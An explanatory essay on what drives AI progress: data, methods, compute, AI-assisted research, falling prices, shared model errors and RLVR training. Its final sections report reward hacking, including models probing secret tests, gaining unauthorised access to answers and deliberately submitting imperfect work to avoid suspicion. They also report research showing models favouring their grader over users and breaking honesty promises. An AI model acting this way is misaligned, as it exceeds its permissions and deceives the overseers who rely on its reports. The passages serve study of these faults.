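Better data may be part of the explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han varied methods and data separately. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve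 a model.

Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, six years of better data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes had one of 3.7. Because these gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, and on that measure better data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

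Patel and Han regard the gains from better recipes and better data as mostly independent, because a recipe effect plus a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap considerably when measured in units of computing. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold.

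The benchmarks also affected which data looked good. The Pile, a dataset with 22 sources including program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the Reddit-based pages. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of questions in ordinary English prose. A test of legal or technical work might well reverse the ranking. Strict filtering could make a model worse on the kinds of text the filter removes, and a higher average score on general questions would not reveal this.

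The experiment provides weaker evidence about the largest models. They may have enough capacity to learn from poor text that would keep a small model from learning better material. Many improvements in method are also meant to keep large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up in small runs.

### Old inventions that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the measured gain in efficiency to a few methods whose advantage grows as more computing is used. They first swapped the parts of a small modern transformer for older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including replacing the LSTM (the standard language network before the transformer), improved it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7.

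The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7 over an earlier rule, which gave large models too little data. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total efficiency gain of roughly 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain.

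If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from older ones that yield larger gains as models grow. One example is a series of ever larger models that share one design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a standard transformer. Developers with small computing budgets would also have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress raised efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations.

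The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. A modest error in the slope would greatly change the figure of 352, but the two methods still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25%. They ran no experiments on data.

### Methods, data or scale

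The studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Mertens and colleagues explain why the best model of 2025 beat the best of 2023, which they attribute mainly to a computing budget 5,000 times larger. Patel and Han hold the budget fixed at a low level, where the benefits of scale cannot appear. Gundlach and colleagues show that even the gains credited to methods may depend on growing budgets. If so, progress in methods would slow if computing stopped growing. If better data is the main cause of the gains, progress could continue on a fixed budget for as long as developers find or make better data.

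Recent experience counts against explanations that rely on scale alone. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training computing, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The MIT study estimated that GPT-4.5, a much weaker model, took about 40 times 10^26 operations. Even if that estimate is several times too high, most of the newer models are more capable and took less computing to train.

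Much of the recent gain came after pretraining, and the studies of recipes, data and scale mostly leave that gain out. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same pretraining loss.

Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his account, because researchers need computing to find better methods as well as to train the final model. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small trials may also give researchers no reason to pursue a method whose benefit grows with scale. The operations in the final training run are therefore only part of the computing used to develop a model.

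### AI's contribution to AI research

AI models now do some of this research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, the company's scores on its capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. It estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but considers this figure very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People still directed the research and used Claude mainly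 as an assistant.

METR says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look better. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The most important caveat for reliability, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so a doubled rate of progress on them is weak evidence about work with vague instructions or no clear right answer.

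In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing. A researcher writing for METR (2026) in July guessed that people would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall speed of research. Some of the extra output is also worth little, such as code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

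OpenAI attributes less of AI's progress to AI itself. Automation only partly caused the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). Both accounts may be right, since they concern different companies and measures.

Automated research is likely to help most where experiments produce a clear score. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that choosing training data is one such task, because an AI system could train small models on different datasets and keep the dataset that gives the best results. Rare failures in real-world use can't be measured as quickly, so automated research could raise test scores much faster than it removes those failures.

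### What a lower price changes

Better methods, cheaper hardware and competition between sellers reduce what users pay for a given ability. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of some abilities has fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

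Hardware explains only a small part of this if it improves at the traditional pace of Moore's law, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an earlier study of prices, which found that efficiency improved about threefold a year after excluding the effects of hardware and competition. All these figures are for a constant average score, but the failures behind that score can change. A small, cheap model may match an older, larger one on a test and still lack rare knowledge that the larger one had.

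A 13-fold fall in price lets a user make 13 attempts at a task for what one used to cost, or spend part of the money on checking. How much the extra attempts help depends on how well the answers are checked. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a hard task, each attempt is independent, and an automatic checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The user takes the first answer that the checker accepts. With 13 attempts, the user gets a right answer about 60% of the time, a wrong one 27% of the time and none 13% of the time. That is far better than a single attempt, but 31% of the accepted answers are wrong, and lowering that share would require a better checker or a better agent rather than more attempts.

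Lower prices also make it worthwhile to use AI for work that nobody would have paid for before. If screening a document costs as much as answering one of those science questions, the price of screening a million documents fell from $300,000 to $400. Human review has not become cheaper in the same way. At $30 an hour and one minute per document, checking them all by hand would cost $500,000, more than a thousand times the cost of the screening. A firm will probably check only a small sample and miss most of the errors.

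## How one pretrained model came to serve many applications

Cheaper AI leads to new uses only if a model can do new tasks without a separate training project for each. Until the late 2010s, most new tasks required such a project. A company that wanted to sort customer emails, read invoices and flag fraud would collect a labelled dataset for each job and train a network on it. Labelling 10,000 examples for each of twenty jobs, at 30 seconds an example, takes about 1,700 hours. The same company can now describe all twenty jobs in writing to one model. Developers made this possible by converting every kind of data into one format, using one network design for all of it, and training the network before anyone knew what its tasks would be.

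### Turning data into tokens

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. Training adjusts those numbers along with the other weights. Program code is already text, so it needs no special treatment.

Developers must convert other kinds of data into lists of the same length. A common method for images is to cut the picture into squares. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square holds 768 numbers, and multiplying them by a table of weights produces a list of the right length. For sound, software cuts the recording into short slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. Actions can be tokens too. If a robot's joint turns through 180°, developers can divide that range into 256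 steps of about 0.7° and give each step a token. A model can write a mouse click as text, with its coordinates.

After this conversion, predicting the next token can mean continuing a sentence, naming the object in a photograph or choosing where to click. The conversion can also lose information. If software shrinks a scanned contract until the small print is illegible, the network cannot recover the missing text.

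### The transformer

Engineers used to choose a network design to suit the data. Convolutional networks scanned images with small filters, and recurrent networks such as the LSTM processed text one word at a time. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, accepts any sequence of tokens. Its central operation, attention, lets each token take in information from other tokens.

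For every token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To update token i:

1. It multiplies the query of token i by the key of each token j, number by number, adds the results and divides by the square root of the list's length. This gives a score s(i, j).
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: weight(i, j) = e^s(i, j) / (sum of e^s(i, k) over all tokens k).
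3. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

In "Anna put the cup on the table, and then she", suppose the scores for "she" are 3 for "Anna" and 0 for both "cup" and "table", ignoring the other words. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the attention weights are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the updated list for "she" contains mostly information about Anna. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

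This calculation doesn't depend on where the tokens came from, so a word in a question can use information from a square of a photograph. A recurrent network has to process a training passage one word at a time, but a transformer processes all the tokens at once, which made training on very large datasets practical. But doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

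### From pretraining to prompts

Pretraining on varied text gives a model many abilities that no one trained it for separately, because predicting the next token may require knowing grammar in one passage and arithmetic or French in another. Developers can then fine-tune the model by continuing gradient descent on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The model already has useful features, so it needs far fewer examples than one that starts from random weights. This reuse of earlier learning is called transfer.

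At first, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model for each task. Later, they fine-tuned single models on many kinds of instructions paired with good responses, and these models could follow instructions that were not in the training data. Users can also put a few examples in the prompt. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) describes this as in-context learning, where the model works out an answer from the examples without any training on such queries. The model's weights do not change. Pretraining plausibly produces this ability because glossaries, tables and lists repeat a pattern, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts the next entry better.

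Developers used to rely on a labelled dataset to define the task and train the model, and they tested the model on examples held back from training. A builder who writes a prompt with three examples avoids labelling a training set but has almost no evidence of how often the application will fail. The builder still has to collect labelled cases to find out.

### Specialised networks for science

Deep learning also spread into new fields through networks built for a single task. Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. To make a ten-day forecast, it repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.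 It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public archive.

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both have plentiful records and a clear target. Weather records already include the label for each training example, which is the weather six hours later, and a protein's measured structure shows how far off each predicted atom is. Deep learning is harder to apply in fields that lack one of these. Doctors may have only a few hundred records of a rare disease, and city planners have plenty of records but no agreed measure of a good street.

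A specialised network is easier to test, because its builders know which inputs it will receive and can score every output. Its training data can still be unrepresentative. For example, some proteins are hard to study in the laboratory, so fewer of them appear in the data.

### Applications whose inputs nobody can list

People who build an application on a general model usually know less about its training data than people who train their own. Someone who trained a network on X-rays knew which hospitals the images came from, but the builder of a legal assistant on a commercial model doesn't know how much of a given country's law was in the training data, and has to test how well the model knows that law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and the best answered 90.5% of the questions correctly.

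Even a careful test covers little of what users may ask. If an assistant accepts 20 types of document in 50 languages on 40 subjects, there are 40,000 combinations, and a test of 1,000 cases can include at most 2.5% of them. A model that handles tax letters in Spanish and Polish will probably handle them in Czech, but a builder who relies on this is guessing how the model generalises. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that weaknesses are hard to predict when a model was trained for no particular task and nobody can interpret its inner workings.

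Builders can narrow the range of requests by replacing a free text box with a form. They can also sample real requests after launch and have people grade the answers, which gives a valid estimate of accuracy as long as users keep asking similar things. Despite the uncertainty, broad pretraining often makes a model more robust to unfamiliar inputs than a network trained only on the builders' own data would be.

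### Shared models and shared errors

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that training a leading model is so expensive that its owner needs many uses to recover the cost, so different applications normally share a model. Sharing doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms process the same unusual kind of invoice, and any given model has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the firms use 1,000 independent models, about ten will make the mistake. If they share one model, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will.

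Buying from different companies gives less protection than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took pairs of models and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
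| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the two have no publicly known connection.

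The same team had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared error can't explain the whole difference.

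Random guessing is also a weak baseline for the exam questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone, and the correlation emerged as the team added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

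Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They compared each pair's agreement with a stricter standard than random guessing, using the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance under this standard and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. They measured likeness by how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together. Choosing dissimilar models therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

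Why models make the same mistakes matters less to a firm that uses one model to check another, because the check fails whenever both are wrong in the same way, whether the question was hard or their training had the same gap. On the Colombian questions, models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better, and the correlation between their errors was 0.42 across companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

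Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

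The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models' creative answers are all alike. It found that much of the similarity came from the models answering the same prompt, but some remained after adjusting for this.

### When the provider changes the model

Most applications send their requests to a model on the provider's computers, so a change to that model reaches all of them at once. Developers choose when to install a new version of an ordinary software library. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a hosted model can change while its name and address stay the same. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This was partly because the later version put formatting marks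 around its code, which prevented software from running the output unedited, even though a human reader could ignore them.

An update can also raise average accuracy while breaking cases that used to work. If it corrects 5% of cases and breaks 3%, accuracy rises from, say, 90% to 92%, but a firm whose work falls mostly in the 3% is much worse off. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found broken cases across several model families and six benchmarks, and found no single measure, including the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted which cases would break. The share of broken cases can be small. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how well documents match a search, and found a share of 2.3% for one method when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash.

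Providers sometimes accept worse performance in one area to improve another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind free ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), answers in a health test became 12% shorter, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. According to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier admitted that GPT-5.2 was worse at writing because the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

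Other faults come from the systems around the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how traffic was distributed raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, received at least one degraded response. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

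Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, in spring 2026. One change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, this happened at every later turn of the session, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests failed to catch the bug. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

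The same central control speeds up repairs. Within two weeks of first correcting the 2025 routing bug, Anthropic had fixed it on every platform that sold the model, and customers did not have to retrain or install anything. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users, it withdrew the update from a service with 500 million weekly users. If thousands of firms had each trained their own model, each would have had to find and fix its own faults, and many would have had too few users for the rare ones to be noticed.

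### Why total failures can rise as the failure rate falls

The number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, there are five times as many failures (10 × 0.5 = 5).

Actual use has grown by more than that. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Altman's figures in Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for all the company's products in September 2026. As an illustration, suppose that each user makes ten requests a week and that the share of answers with a significant error fell from 2% to 1%:

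| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 1.2 billion |
| Requests a week | 1 billion | 12 billion |
| Assumed failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures a week | 20 million | 120 million |

If use grows twelvefold while the failure rate halves, total failures rise sixfold. The rate would have to fall to a twelfth of its old level to keep the total constant. A halving is realistic for one generation of models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. That test used conversations in which users had flagged errors, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Traffic from other companies' software has grown faster than the number of users, from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to more than 15 billion in 2026, by OpenAI's count.

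The number of successful answers also grows, from 980 million a week to nearly 12 billion in this example, and each user is better off. The total number of failures matters more to people who deal with them and whose numbers have not grown twelvefold, such as judges who receive filings that cite invented cases. The total also matters when failures are rare and severe. If one request in a billion led to a serious injury in 2023, and the rate has since halved, injuries have risen from one a week to six.

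## Training on checkable answers and the uneven skill it produces

How often a general model fails depends heavily on what its developers do after pretraining. Next-token prediction favours whatever text is likely to come next, so a common mistake can score as well as the truth. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This can favour right answers if there is a way to identify them. Developers therefore make heavy use of tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

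### Reinforcing the better attempts

A common version, group-relative training, works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task. They differ because the software picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities.
2. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

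4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

If a model attempts a task four times and passes once, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If three of the four attempts pass, each success gets only 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four pass or all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

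RLVR therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of four attempts has a 4% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when a bad argument ends in a lucky guess, training reinforces the argument along with the answer.

Checkers make mistakes too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how these mistakes affect group-relative training. The result depends on J, the share of right attempts the checker passes minus the share of wrong ones it passes. A checker that passes 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and the model still learns to give right answers. At a J of zero it learns nothing, and below zero training makes wrong answers more common until they dominate. J can be negative on a single task even if the checker is good on average, for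 example when the task's test lists the wrong expected output.

### Reasoning before answering

RLVR also made it worthwhile to use more computation on each answer. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations per token. If it writes 5,000 tokens of working before it answers, it does about 5,000 times as much calculation as it would for a one-token reply. It can also use its earlier results in later steps, try a second method and go back if the two disagree. Training makes these behaviors more common because attempts that include them pass the checker more often, so developers don't have to script them.

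OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show that using 100 times as much computing per answer raised its score on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only half as much as a tenfold increase in computing per answer, so the same gain from training alone would have taken about 10,000 times as much training.

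Longer reasoning helps most with mistakes that a model can catch by checking its work, such as arithmetic errors. It helps much less with missing knowledge. A model that never learned the date of an obscure court ruling can't work it out by reasoning longer and needs to look it up.

### New ability or more dependable ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more consistently. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites studies in which RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k. That would mean a model succeeds more often on its first attempt after RLVR, but solves fewer of the problems when given many attempts than it did before.

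To see how this can happen, suppose a pretrained model has a 30% chance of success at each attempt on every one of ten tasks. After RLVR, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 30% | 72% |
| At least one of 50 succeeds | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Three out of three succeed | 2.7% | 58% |

For most users the trained model is far more reliable. But some of its random failures have become systematic ones, which retries cannot fix.

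The likely cause is a loss of variety. If a model has two ways of solving problems and one works slightly more often, training keeps shifting probability towards that one, and the other may disappear even if it was the only one that worked on certain tasks. *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses this loss mathematically and argues that it damages creative problem-solving. Several research teams have tried to prevent it by rewarding a whole set of attempts if any of them succeeds, or by adding a bonus for exploring.

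*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that training can do more than make existing answers more frequent. In its experiments, an agent had to open artificial chests, sometimes by switching to a hammer after its usual tool failed. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining text showed such a switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to do it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general skill that carried over. When switches were too rare in the pretraining text, however, reinforcement learning made the agent perform worse than it did without it.

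The distinction between new and existing ability is also less clear in long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 correct choices and a model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. It will finish the proof about once in five billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the figure to 99% per choice, it will finish 37% of the time. The model could already make each choice correctly, but in practice its ability to finish the proof is new. Researchers running a pass@k experiment with a few hundred attempts would also count it as new, so the result depends partly on how many attempts they make.

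### Why skill becomes uneven

RLVR improves a model most where scoring is cheap. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 tasks and must score eight attempts at each, or 800,000 in total. If an automatic test costs a tenth of a cent per attempt, scoring costs $800. If the attempts are legal briefs and a lawyer charges $100 to grade each one, scoring costs $80 million. Developers can use another model as the grader, but *Rate or Fate?* warns that this may add systematic biases, which do not average out as random errors do.

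Some work also has no answer to check until long afterwards. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives examples from astronomy. Ancient critics rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun because the nearer stars would then appear to shift position over the year. They do shift, but nobody measured it until 1838. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and found Neptune almost exactly where they had predicted. They proposed another planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. When these planets were proposed, a grader could not have told which proposal was right. The essay's argument applies to judging theories, but much other scientific work, such as writing analysis code, gives feedback within minutes.

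Researchers call an uneven profile of this kind jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose a way to measure it. For each task i, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

z(i) = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap each z-score at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index J (unrelated to the checker's J) is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores. A model with the same lead over people on every task, or the same deficit on every task, has an index of 0.

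Their worked example has two tasks, AIME mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more on its weaker one. Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make models more jagged but did not test this, and two tasks are too few to establish a trend. A computer can check the answers to both tasks, so the example can't show whether performance on work that is hard to check has fallen behind. The cap also has a drawback, because once a model reaches the limit in mathematics, further gains there leave the index unchanged.

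It is hard to pin down what makes a task suit AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt describes such tasks as software work that is easy and cheap to verify and needs few new ideas. One researcher tested this and similar proposals on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate). GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could cheaply check its own score and whether the task resembled likely training material. The researcher then compared four models' actual success rates with those predicted by their time horizons.

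Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was statistically significant, and it was barely significant on one of the measures. Having an easy way to check the score made no clear difference. But nearly all the tasks were software problems that a computer could grade, so the analysis had little chance of detecting a difference between checkable and uncheckable work. The researcher still thinks that agents are much better at some tasks than others, and guesses that they do better when a task resembles their training tasks and when a solution can be improved in small steps. The main reasons to expect an advantage on checkable work are therefore how RLVR works and the rapid progress in mathematics and code.

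### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task. It is the characteristic fault of RLVR because the training program receives only the score. Suppose the test for a programming task mistakenly requires a wrong output. Of four attempts, one solves the problem correctly but fails the test, two are wrong and also fail, and one detects the test and prints the required output. The cheating attempt passes and gets an advantage of 1.73, while the correct solution gets −0.58, so training makes the correct solution less likely.

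Developers can't find every such fault, and a capable model may find faults they missed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

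It is less clear how far the habit extends beyond graded work. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated often on graded tasks but otherwise behaved as well as the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it had refused when they added a prompt saying that its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

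### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the users and the grader agree. To tell the two models apart, Højmark and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give users and the grader conflicting preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

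The team first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more, on average, than earlier ones. Preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

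Another experiment made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it would have done well on a test that visibly rewards honesty. The team also studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. When the normal model believed that the grader preferred a behaviour, it shifted towards that behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

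These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. vigji (2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RLVR (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). That was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too different to produce the effect, but the finding is a reason not to assume that all RLVR produces it.

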